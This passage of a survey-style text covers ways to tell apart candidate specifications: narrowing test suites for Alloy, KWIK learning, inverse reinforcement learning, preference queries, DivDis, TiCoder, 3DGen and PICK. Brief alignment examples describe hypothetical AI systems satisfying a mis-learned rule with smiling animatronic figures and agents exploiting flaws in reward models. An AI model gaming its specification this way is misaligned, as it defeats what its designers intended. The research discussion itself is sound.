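The lower limit on the size of a minimal suite, log2 N, follows from the counting argument for the refund shop. Cunha and Macedo prove the upper limit, N − 1, by constructing a decision tree. Since no two candidates are equivalent, some case divides them into two non-empty groups. Another case divides each group that still has more than one member, and so on until every candidate is alone. A tree with N end points has N − 1 branching points, so it contains at most N − 1 different cases. These cases form a narrowing suite because any two candidates are separated by the case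 at one of the branching points.

Their main example is a policy for access to rooms, written in the specification language Alloy. Only researchers should be able to enter a secure lab. The policy requires every employee to have a key to some other room but does not stop employees from also having a key to the lab. Four possible repairs all keep employees out of the lab, so that requirement cannot decide between them. Two test cases can:

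| Repair | Case 1: an employee has no keys | Case 2: an employee has an ordinary key, and a researcher has no lab key |
|---|---|---|
| Every employee has an ordinary key and no lab key | forbid | allow |
| No employee has a lab key | allow | allow |
| No employee has any key | allow | forbid |
| Every employee has an ordinary key, and the people with lab keys are exactly the researchers | forbid | forbid |

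The building's manager can judge these two situations without reading Alloy. If both are acceptable, the second repair is right. If employees must have keys but researchers need not have access to the lab, the first is right.

Cunha and Macedo offer two algorithms. The faster one builds the decision tree by taking a group of candidates and checking whether a case from another branch already divides it. If none does, it calls the solver for any new case that at least one candidate in the group allows and at least one forbids.

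The size of the suite therefore depends partly on which cases the solver happens to return. In the refund shop, it might return case B and then case C, which together distinguish all four candidates, R1 to R4. If it returns case D first, that case separates only R1 from the others, and distinguishing the remaining three takes two more cases, for a total of three.

The optimal algorithm finds a minimal suite in a single call to a solver. For N candidates, it starts with N − 1 blank cases, the most that a minimal suite could need, each with a switch that determines whether it is in the suite. The solver must fill in the cases so that every pair of candidates differs on at least one case that is switched on, with as few switches on as possible. With v yes/no features, the problem has (v + N + 1)(N − 1) unknowns, which is 24 for the four candidates in the refund shop and 864 for 28 candidates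 with the same three features.

### Why the smallest suite is hard to find

Finding the smallest suite is closely related to the minimum test set problem, which is NP-hard. The goal in that problem is to choose, from a given list of yes/no tests, the fewest that separate every pair of objects in a collection. Here the objects are the candidates, and each case is a test that a candidate passes if it allows the case. With 28 candidates, a narrowing suite has to separate all 378 pairs, while a teacher who already knows the right rule only has to separate it from the other 27.

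Heuristics for the minimum test set problem need the list of tests as input. For a narrowing suite, that list would have to include a case for every combination of verdicts that can occur. With 28 candidates there could be up to 2^28 combinations (about 268 million), and the solver would have to search for them. The faster algorithm makes at most 27 calls to the solver.

Cunha and Macedo tested both algorithms on 28 requirements, written in ordinary language, from exercises on a website where students learn Alloy. For each requirement, the candidates were the correct formula and the wrong ones that students had submitted most often. The researchers varied the number of candidates from 4 to 28 in steps of four, which gave 196 problems, and ran each problem on a laptop with a time limit of 60 seconds.

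The faster algorithm solved all 196. The optimal algorithm solved fewer and fewer as the number of candidates grew, and for one requirement it ran out of time even with four candidates. Where both finished, the faster algorithm's suites tended to be about twice as large as the optimal algorithm's. With 28 candidates, the faster algorithm's median suite had 14 cases, compared with a theoretical minimum of 5 and a maximum of 27.

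Cunha and Macedo believe that judging 14 cases is much easier than comparing 28 formulas. This is plausible, but the evaluation measured only running time and suite size, not how well people answered. The correct formula was also always among the candidates. The test is realistic in one respect, because the students' errors are misreadings that people actually produce.

In these 196 problems, no case could contain more than three objects of each basic type, such as people or keys. Two formulas that differ only when there are four people would therefore appear equivalent. Larger limits slowed both algorithms and, with 16 candidates, did not make the suites smaller. Cunha and Macedo consider a limit of three close to ideal, which fits the common view among Alloy users that small examples reveal most errors. A rule such as "no more than five people may have lab keys" would still need a larger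 limit.

### One exchange or several

Preparing the whole suite in advance saves exchanges with the expert, but the expert may have to judge many more cases. For the refund deadline of 0 to 1,023 days, a designer who chooses each question after seeing the previous answer needs ten questions. A suite prepared in advance needs 1,023, because each pair of neighbouring deadlines needs its own case. Deadlines of 30 and 31 days, for example, differ only for a request on day 31.

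As a compromise, the designer could ask in two rounds. The first 31 cases would divide the deadlines into 32 blocks of 32, and after getting the answers, the designer would send another 31 to find the right deadline within one block. This takes 62 answers in total. Asking ten questions one at a time is better if the manager is in the next room, but two rounds could save most of a year if the answers come from a committee that meets once a month.

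Cunha and Macedo point out that a designer using their faster algorithm can choose to show the user each case as soon as the solver finds it. The algorithm can then skip the branch that the user's answer excludes, which makes it a yes/no version of Shriver and colleagues' method.

### Suites that always pick a winner

The two approaches also differ in whether they can show that all the candidates are wrong. A suite with exactly log2 N cases cannot, because every pattern of answers matches one of the candidates. The two cases for the room policy form such a suite, so one of the four repairs will appear to be right whatever the building manager answers.

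Cases B and C have the same weakness when used to choose among R1 to R4 in the refund shop. If the intended rule is "approve if any feature holds", the manager approves both cases, which leaves only R3, "approve if the item is cheap". R3 would then wrongly refuse cases A, D and E, half of the six unseen cases.

Adding case A to the suite exposes the error. The manager approves all three cases, but R3 refuses A, R1 refuses C, and R2 and R4 refuse B. No candidate matches the manager's answers, so either the right rule is missing or the manager has made a mistake. Case D or E would also have exposed the error, but case F would not, because R3 and the manager both approve it.

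Each added case makes a missing rule easier to detect. Besides R1 to R4, 60 of the 256 possible rules fit the shop's log. If the manager means one of those 60, and it gives the same answers as one of the four candidates on every case in the suite, the suite won't reveal that the manager's rule is missing.

| Cases in the suite | Possible patterns of answers | Patterns that match a candidate | Missing rules that go unnoticed |
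|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 4 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| A, B, C | 8 | 4 | 28 of 60 |
| A, B, C, D | 16 | 4 | 12 of 60 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 32 | 4 | 4 of 60 |
| All six | 64 | 4 | none |

Asking one question at a time is worse at revealing that all the candidates are wrong if the answers are only yes or no. Each discriminating question splits the remaining candidates between yes and no, so either answer leaves at least one, and the loop ends with a winner even when none is right. LtlTalk has this weakness, and its limit on the number of candidates makes it more likely that the right rule is missing. The loop of Jha and colleagues can do better because the answerer supplies an output, which may match no candidate, as when the disguised program turned 3 into 5.

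A designer who wants few questions and some protection can ask the manager one question at a time, then ask about a few more cases once only one candidate remains. None of the solver-based loops would generate these extra cases, because there are no longer multiple candidates to tell apart. The designer could draw them at random or reuse cases that separated candidates the loop has already eliminated.

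The larger suites from Cunha and Macedo's faster algorithm provide some of this protection against a rule missing from the candidates, without further effort. A suite of 14 cases has 16,384 possible patterns of answers, and only 28 of them match one of the 28 candidates. A suite of five cases, the theoretical minimum, would have 32 patterns, and 28 of them would match a candidate. These proportions overstate the protection, because a missing rule is likely to resemble one of the candidates and give the same answers on most cases.

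## Ambiguous training data as an alignment problem, 2015–2022

The methods described so far start from a list of candidates, or from a language in which a computer can construct them. Training a neural network on examples provides neither. It produces a single rule that nobody can read, and the network's output does not show whether other rules would have fitted the examples equally well. From about 2015, AI alignment researchers asked how such a system could detect that its training data left a question open and ask a person to answer it.

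### Features that never vary in the data

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a powerful system that learns what to value from outcomes that people have rated. If the examples show happy people with high ratings and people in pointless suffering with low ones, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. The system could satisfy that rule by building smiling animatronic figures. A single example of such a figure with a low rating would exclude the rule, but it may not occur to anyone to include one, and the people who write the tests would probably overlook it too.

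Soares wants a system to identify features that might matter but that its data provide no information about, and to ask its operators about them. The order of the questions is a problem. Soares describes a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

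Choosing the question that splits the candidates most evenly does not prevent this. Suppose the system describes outcomes by 1,000 yes/no features, and 950 of them have the same value in every training example. For each of the 950, a rule that ignores the feature and a rule that depends on it both fit the data. If all these rules count equally, a question about wind is as informative as a question about brains. If only one of the 950 matters and the system asks about them in random order, it needs about 475 questions on average to reach it.

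The system needs some prior idea of what people care about. Soares suggests studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples. He also points out that a system with a detailed model of people may already have the information that they care more about brains than breezes, but its designers would still have to make it use that information correctly.

A system also cannot ask about a feature that is missing from its description of the world. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. On a physical circuit board, the algorithm turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation with the features people thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. A system relying on that simulation could not have asked about radio reception, because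 the simulation did not include it.

### The tank classifier

Alignment researchers often illustrate ambiguous data with a story about the US Army. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version, the army photographed a wood without tanks on a cloudy day and the same wood with tanks on a sunny day. A neural network learned to tell the two sets apart, including photographs that the researchers had held back from training. It failed completely on newly taken photographs because it had learned to recognise sunny weather.

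The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades that differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None can be traced to an original report. The likely source is a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The story has kept changing since. Soares cites the Dreyfus version but puts the tanks under clouds, while *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) cites it for a network that distinguishes Soviet tanks from American ones. The story is best treated as a parable about the following four kinds of photograph.

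| Photograph | In the training set? | Rule "contains a tank" | Rule "taken in sunshine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | yes | tank | tank |
| No tank, cloudy | yes | no tank | no tank |
| Tank, cloudy | no | tank | no tank |
| No tank, sunny | no | no tank | tank |

Either of the last two photographs would separate the rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that an ordinary query-learning algorithm might not show the user either one. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the system would probably learn it first and then search for the exact cut-off by showing the user fields of random pixels at medium brightness. The user, unaware of what the system was doing, would answer "not a tank" each time, and the system would learn that only very bright pictures count as tanks. In Yudkowsky's view, finding the boundary of one concept is not obviously the same problem as noticing that the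 examples could have been meant to convey a different one.

The best test question depends on which rules the system considers and how it weights them. Suppose it considers 1,024 brightness cut-offs and the single rule "contains a tank". If all 1,025 rules count equally, an empty picture of medium brightness splits them best. After ten "no" answers to empty pictures chosen this way, only the highest cut-off and the tank rule remain, so the system doesn't have to ask about a tank until the eleventh question. If the designer instead gives half of the probability to the brightness rules together and half to the tank rule, the best first question is a tank on a cloudy day, and one answer shows whether brightness or the tank matters. But a system that considers only brightness rules will settle on the highest cut-off without ever asking about a tank.

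Yudkowsky suggests some ways to find the second idea. The designer could generate random pictures that fit the learned concept and train another network to tell them from the real positive examples. If the learned concept is "bright", the other network can tell the two sets apart by detecting the tanks in the real examples. The designer could also block the learned concept and see whether the system can learn a different one from the same data.

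One commenter on the page thought a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about a new photograph, so the difficulty would instead be motivating it to ask. The reply was that a system still learning what a user is, or what a user wants, cannot rely on that ability for its most basic inferences. The commenter accepted this and added that early inferences can guide later ones if the designer knows how far to trust the early ones.

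### Answering only when every candidate agrees

Taylor and colleagues considered KWIK, a method that allows the system no mistakes. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) had developed it in *Knows What It Knows* for agents that explore an unfamiliar environment.

In their introductory example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes whose costs depend on unknown weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. If it then settles on one plausible set of weights, it may estimate that the other routes cost 14 each and keep taking the middle one forever, although the top route costs only 12. A more careful agent works out which costs are the same under every set of weights that fits its observations. It finds that it can calculate the cost of the bottom route but not the top one, so it tries the top route next.

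Li and colleagues turn this idea into a game:

1. An opponent picks the true rule from a hypothesis space that the learner knows.
2. The opponent presents a case, which can be any case at all.
3. The learner either gives a verdict or says "I don't know".
4. A wrong verdict loses the game. After "I don't know", the learner sees the right verdict and the game continues.

The learner's chance of losing must stay below a chosen limit δ, and there must be a limit on how often it outputs "I don't know". A numerical answer counts as wrong when it is off by more than a chosen margin ε.

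With a finite set of N candidates and error-free answers, the learner can avoid mistakes by giving a verdict only when all remaining candidates agree. Every case on which it abstains is a discriminating test case, so the usual limit of N − 1 questions applies. In the refund shop, an agent that considers R1 to R4 would consult the manager at most three times and make no mistakes. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible troublemaker–peacemaker pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times, although 1,048,576 different groups could turn up.

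The guarantee does not require new cases to resemble the training data. Taylor and colleagues consider this important because a system's own behaviour can change the cases it encounters. In their version of the tank story, the Soviets might disguise their tanks as American ones once they knew about the classifier. Taylor and colleagues also reject methods guaranteed to include the right answer only about 95% of the time, because a single mistake could be too harmful.

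The KWIK learner, however, cannot choose its cases. A designer who can choose them needs 20 questions to identify a checklist rule with 20 features. The opponent in the KWIK game can present requests that each lack many features, so that a refusal shows only that at least one of the missing features is on the list. Li and colleagues report that for n features the number of abstentions can grow in proportion to 2^(n/2). A learner that refuses whenever it is unsure, and is told about its mistakes, makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 21 for this shop, all of them wrongful refusals. If these are easy to correct, refusing in doubtful cases may be a better policy than abstaining.

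Inconsistent answers increase the number of rulings a learner needs. Suppose managers approve a certain type of request only some of the time, and the learner must estimate how often. By the formula of Li and colleagues, it needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) rulings to come within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ. To come within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs 738 rulings on that one type of request.

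According to *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a learner can win the KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning game with high probability if the hypothesis space is a small finite set or a class of linear rules with few dimensions. Taylor and colleagues knew of no efficient KWIK algorithm for anything as complex as a neural network.

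### When the true rule is missing

MIRI names realizability as one of the main problems with KWIK learning. The system's hypotheses have to be small enough for it to hold, so the real world will not be among them.

If the true rule is not among the candidates, the agent can be wrong without ever saying "I don't know". In the refund shop, when the manager meant R5 and the rulings on B and C left only R3, a KWIK agent would refuse case A without consulting anybody. With only one candidate left, there would be no disagreement to prompt a question, so the agent would never receive another ruling that could correct it. The algorithm checks whether any candidate still fits, but at least one always does, as in any loop that asks one yes/no question at a time.

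In 2011 Szita and Szepesvári developed a version that tolerates some missing rules. Taylor and colleagues object that the number of labels it requires can be exponential in the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

MIRI describes a weaker assumption, a "grain of truth". Suppose the true probability of each rule is P(f) and the system assigns it Q(f). The assumption is that

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

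for every rule f and some fixed k. With k = 100, a rule with a true probability of 10% must get at least 0.1% from the system. The system's probabilities can therefore be badly wrong, but it must not exclude anything that might be true. MIRI reported initial results suggesting that a system could do well under this assumption in some settings, and called the work unfinished. The assumption would not have helped with the circuit board, where the simulation left radio reception out altogether.

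### Two rewards, one behaviour

Designers often specify behaviour through a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and let the system find the actions that yield the most reward. If nobody can write the function down, designers can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer it from what a person does. The candidate specifications are then reward functions, and many of them usually fit the person's behaviour.

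Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reasons why more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. A constant reward fits anything a person does, because every behaviour is optimal when all situations earn the same reward. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes behaviour. Amin and Singh consider these ambiguities unavoidable and mostly harmless, as it makes no difference whether an agent counts in dollars or cents. But two reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, and observing behaviour in a well-chosen new environment can distinguish them.

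In one published example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding. In another, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 20% and the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.8^7, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

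Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent choose within each pair, which halves the candidates for the best square. Repeating this finds the best square, and a similar procedure finds the worst. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the worst square or the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, and the odds show how rewarding the square is. The experimenter can do this for all the squares at once, because the agent's policy includes a choice for each. With 100 squares, the experimenter needs seven environments to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven more to determine all the other rewards to within 1% of the range.

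For real experimenters, who have fewer options, Amin and Singh propose a greedy strategy that picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions. They prove that it needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from any single maze was still off by more than 5 on at least one square, but they report that choosing mazes to shrink the set of candidates was effective in identifying the rewards.

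An agent that always takes the best action reveals what it prefers but not by how much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) covers agents that act partly at random and choose better actions more often. For these agents, observing two environments is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The observer must know how often the agent takes each action, and small errors in those estimates can greatly affect the result if the two environments are too similar.

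### Asking people about behaviour they have not seen

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues showed a person two ways for a simulated car to drive and asked which was better. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Each answer makes some sets of weights less likely. The computer then constructs two new drives that the car could physically perform, chosen so that either answer will remove as much of the remaining probability as possible. In the driving simulator, the method found the right weights faster than asking random questions or choosing from a fixed set of drives.

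Later work showed that the criterion can favour uninformative questions. The shares of probability removed by the two possible answers add up to one, so the smaller share is at most a half. Two identical drives reach that maximum if the person picks between them at random, even though the answer gives no information about the weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Erdem Bıyık and colleagues (2019) used a measure that subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer. In simulations and a user study, this measure produced easier questions and faster learning of the reward.

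Designers who do write a reward function can also leave questions open. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The reward function works well when the designer tests it on dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through the lava. The proposed method treats the function only as evidence of what the designer wanted on the training terrain. Any reward for lava is consistent with that evidence, so the robot remains uncertain and, if it plans cautiously, goes around. In simulations, this method greatly reduced trips through lava.

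Such a robot would also avoid harmless terrain that it has not seen before. In an active version by Sören Mindermann and colleagues (2018), the designer instead says which of a set of reward functions would lead to the best behaviour in the training environment. The method chooses the set to make the designer's answer as informative as possible. This version substantially outperformed the original in new test environments.

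Some behaviours are too dangerous to try out just so that a person can rate them. ReQueST, which Siddharth Reddy and colleagues presented in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It uses this model to generate imaginary behaviours for a person to rate, and trains several reward models on the ratings. It looks for behaviours on which the reward models disagree, behaviours they rate very high or very low, and behaviours unlike those already rated. A very high rating for bad behaviour reveals a flaw in the reward models before the agent can exploit it. In a navigation task and a car-racing game, the learned rewards worked better in new situations than those from earlier methods, but all the ratings came from a program that knew the true reward. In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with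 human raters in a simulated 3D environment. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning.

### Separating values from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how well people pursue what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R).

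Suppose the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that no further observation could help. Many pairs still fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Partly rational, with human biases | What the person actually wants |
| Does the same things whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
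| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| The first planner, but aiming for the opposite of its reward | The opposite of what the person wants |

Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the data. A system that acted on the wrong reward function could do great harm. Whatever the system does, under at least one reward function it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

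Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, which usually helps in such situations, does not single out the intended pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows take only a few more instructions than the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter. They argue that the intended pair is longer because it must specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as rational, which differ between cultures and even within one person over time. The last pair is about as long as the intended one, since turning both parts into their opposites takes very little code.

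Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about the intended pair as a conjecture, and Daniel Kokotajlo disputed it in 2019 in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. The shortest description of what someone does might consist of what they want and how they think, in which case the intended pair would be about as short as any other. Simplicity might even favour the intended pair over its opposite. Under the usual formula, each extra bit halves a description's probability, so if the reversal took ten extra bits, the intended pair would be 1,024 times as likely. But a different programming language can change the lengths by more than ten bits, so this is a weak basis for deciding what someone values.

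Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer must add assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hoped that a few assumptions would be enough and that the rest could be learned from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated person with unknown biases. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy usually outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues recommended building in some knowledge of human biases.

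The argument also applies to test cases. A manager's verdict on case B is behaviour, and it shows what the manager wants only if the manager tries to answer correctly and mostly succeeds. If a manager always aimed for the opposite of what they wanted, "approve" would mean "refuse". Nobody seriously expects that, but every method that discards candidates after an answer relies on a similar assumption about whoever answers.

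### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, returned to classifiers like the one in the tank story. Their method, DivDis, implements Yudkowsky's suggestion of looking for a second concept. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples like those the system will be used on.

DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads, that act as separate classifiers. All heads must give the right answers on the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, training makes their answers as independent as possible, so that knowing one head's answer does not help to predict another's. Rewarding disagreement alone could lead one head to learn "sunny" and the other "cloudy", which is the same concept with the labels swapped. If the four kinds of tank photograph are equally common in the unlabelled data, a "tank"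 head and a "sunny" head agree exactly half the time and are independent.

A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. With one "tank" head and one "sunny" head, a single correct label is enough. Lee and colleagues tested the method on image and text tasks in which a misleading feature, such as the background in photographs of birds, correlated with the right answer in the training data. DivDis found heads that relied on the intended feature, and a few labels were enough to select them.

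The method depends heavily on the unlabelled data. If the unlabelled photographs show only sunny tanks and cloudy empty woods, "tank" and "sunny" give the same answer on every one. A head that must be independent of "sunny" then cannot learn "tank", so training pushes it towards something irrelevant. Harold Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis and a similar method could do much worse when the mix of unlabelled examples differed from the one that suited them. Accuracy also depended on the choice of network and its earlier training, and fell by up to 20 percentage points with the second-best choice. Adding more heads did not solve either problem.

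## Choosing among specifications written by language models, 2022–2026

DivDis had to train its classifiers to disagree, but a designer can get rival rules from a language model by asking it several times, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If the refund shop's manager types "refund faulty items returned within 30 days", one version of the rule may count the days from the order and another from the delivery. A computer can run both versions and find a case on which they differ, such as a refund request for a faulty kettle that the customer ordered 35 days ago and received 28 days ago.

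Since 2022, researchers have built several tools for choosing among specifications written by language models. The designer no longer has to choose a rule language or a list of conditions, but the only candidates are those the model happens to write. Unlike a designer who considers only checklist rules, a designer with ten samples doesn't know which rules they have excluded. For example, if all ten samples count a time limit from the order date, a reading that counts from another date is missing, even though the model could have written it.

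### Tests that split the samples

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) studied TiCoder, a tool that has a language model write both candidate programs and tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output, and the user says whether the output is right. The paper used simulated users. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) added a study with real users.

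In TiCoder's running example, a programmer wants a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The request doesn't specify whether "aa_bb_cc" qualifies, and the sampled programs differ on it, so TiCoder prompts the user to decide. A user who wants exactly two sequences answers no, and TiCoder drops every program that accepts the string. If an input makes no sense, such as a negative number for a square-root function, the user can answer "undefined", and TiCoder keeps all the candidates.

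To choose a question, TiCoder runs every candidate on every test. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test scores 1 if it splits ten candidates five to five, 0.25 if it splits them eight to two, and 0 if they all agree. This is the greedy strategy again, except that TiCoder can rank only tests that the model has written. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it inconceivable that a solver could construct distinguishing inputs for a general-purpose language such as Python.

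When a correct program answered in place of the user, the share of tasks on which TiCoder's top program was right rose by about 46 percentage points on average after five questions, across four language models and two sets of Python tasks. A correct program never misjudges a test, as a person might, so the study with people is better evidence of how TiCoder works in practice.

Fifteen participants each completed three tasks, one with each of three assistants. The first assistant showed five candidate programs. The second began by asking the participant to approve or reject two tests, and the third asked for the correct output on the same inputs. Participants gave the correct final answer in 40% of tasks with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third. Only the difference between the first and second was statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort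 with the second and third assistants than with the first, and took no longer.

In one task, participants found it easier to approve an output than to supply one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 approved it. When the assistant left the answer blank, half of the participants incorrectly wrote 3. Some people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A single wrong answer about a test removes every correct program from the candidates, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it imperative that users can skip a test.

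*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but nine of them worked or studied in academia. A more important limit is that the researchers assembled the list of candidates. They included one correct program and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written, and made sure that the tests would catch one or two of the faulty ones. The study therefore supports using tests to choose from a varied list, but does not show how often a language model produces such a list.

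### Packet formats, with a program as the answerer

Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, used GPT-4 to translate internet standards into 3D, a language for describing which sequences of bytes form a valid message. Because 3D is a small formal language, a solver can find packets on which two candidate specifications differ, or show that the two are equivalent, which TiCoder cannot do.

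The researchers used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, to label packets as valid or invalid. For each of 20 formats, they had GPT-4 write five specifications and checked them against the labelled packets. At least one specification passed for nine of the formats. The researchers traced the failures in the other 11 to Wireshark, which doesn't enforce everything in the standards. The GRE standard, for example, requires a version number of zero, but Wireshark accepts other values, probably because it uses the same code for a variant whose version is 1. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, at least one specification passed for every format.

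Wireshark can label thousands of packets, but its labels reflect what an existing program does, which may differ from what the format requires. Any test oracle based on existing code has this weakness. For two formats, 3DGen's specification matched Wireshark but lacked a constraint that engineers had included in a handwritten version. The comparison also exposed mistakes in three handwritten specifications.

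Comparing candidates with each other revealed errors that testing on the labelled packets had missed. Of the eight formats with more than one passing specification, seven had at least two that were not equivalent. For ARP, one of three candidates wrongly accepted any amount of extra data at the end of a message. It had passed because no packet labelled invalid had extra data there. The solver can construct such a packet, and anyone who has read the standard can then decide whether it is valid.

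### PICK and its two votes

When people answer instead of Wireshark, one mistaken answer can again eliminate the right candidate. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that tolerates some mistakes. It works for regular expressions (patterns that define a set of permitted strings), temporal logic and access-control policies.

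The user describes the pattern in words, and a language model returns several candidates, four by default. PICK groups the equivalent ones and shows the user two strings at a time. If each of two candidates permits strings that the other doesn't, PICK can show one string that only the first permits and one that only the second permits. If one candidate permits everything the other does and more, PICK can show one string that both permit and one that only the broader candidate permits. The candidates must therefore be written in a language that allows a computer to work out these differences and draw examples from them. Prasad and colleagues show strings in pairs because research on learning suggests that people notice details more easily when they see contrasting examples side by side.

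The user's answers count as votes. When the user accepts a string, each candidate that permits it gets a vote in favour and each candidate that forbids it gets a vote against. When the user rejects a string, each candidate that permits it gets a vote against, but the others gain nothing, so a candidate can't win just because the user rejected strings that other candidates permit. Two votes against eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one vote in favour. The user can also answer "unsure", which doesn't affect the votes, or change an earlier answer.

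In one run, a user wanted a pattern for Unix file paths and the model supplied four candidates, R1 to R4.

| String | User's verdict | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | for | against | against | for |
| ../a/ | accept | against | for | against | for |
| /a | accept | for | against | against | for |
| // | reject | against | – | – | – |

R3 drops out after the second string, R2 after the third and R1 after the fourth, which leaves R4. If one vote against were enough to remove a candidate, the first two answers would have left only R4. But suppose the user had rejected "/a/a" by mistake. Under the one-vote rule, R1 and R4 would have been removed immediately, the next answer would have removed R3, and PICK would have returned R2. Under the two-vote rule, R4 remains despite the mistake. After all four strings, R2 and R4 each have one vote against them, and a correct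 answer on the next string that separates them removes R2.

In early trials of the one-vote rule, Prasad and colleagues found that many participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two votes reduced the share who did so by 27% on average, ranging from 4% to 52% across the problems. The higher threshold isn't always usable. For example, the patterns a* ("any number of a's") and a+ ("at least one a") differ only on the empty string, so no second string can provide another vote. PICK lowers the threshold in such cases.

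Tolerating mistaken answers requires collecting more answers. In the study of temporal logic, the three problems had 3, 7 and 9 candidates, and participants who found the right one judged a median of 8, 16 and 14 examples respectively. The counting minimum, which is the fewest yes-or-no answers that can distinguish that many candidates, is 2, 3 and 4. Part of the difference comes from the study's stricter rule, which required four votes in favour of the winner.

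Because PICK shows examples in pairs, it can also detect when no candidate is right, unlike most loops that ask one yes/no question at a time. If a user accepts one string that only A permits and another that only B permits, each candidate gets a vote against it.

### What people gained from judging examples

For regular expressions and access-control policies, Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people for each of three conditions. One group chose directly from the list of candidates. The other two judged examples in PICK, one with the list in view and one without it. Participants counted as accurate if they ended with the right candidate. The dates problem had no right candidate, so participants counted as accurate there if they ended with none.

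| Problem | Chose from the list | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

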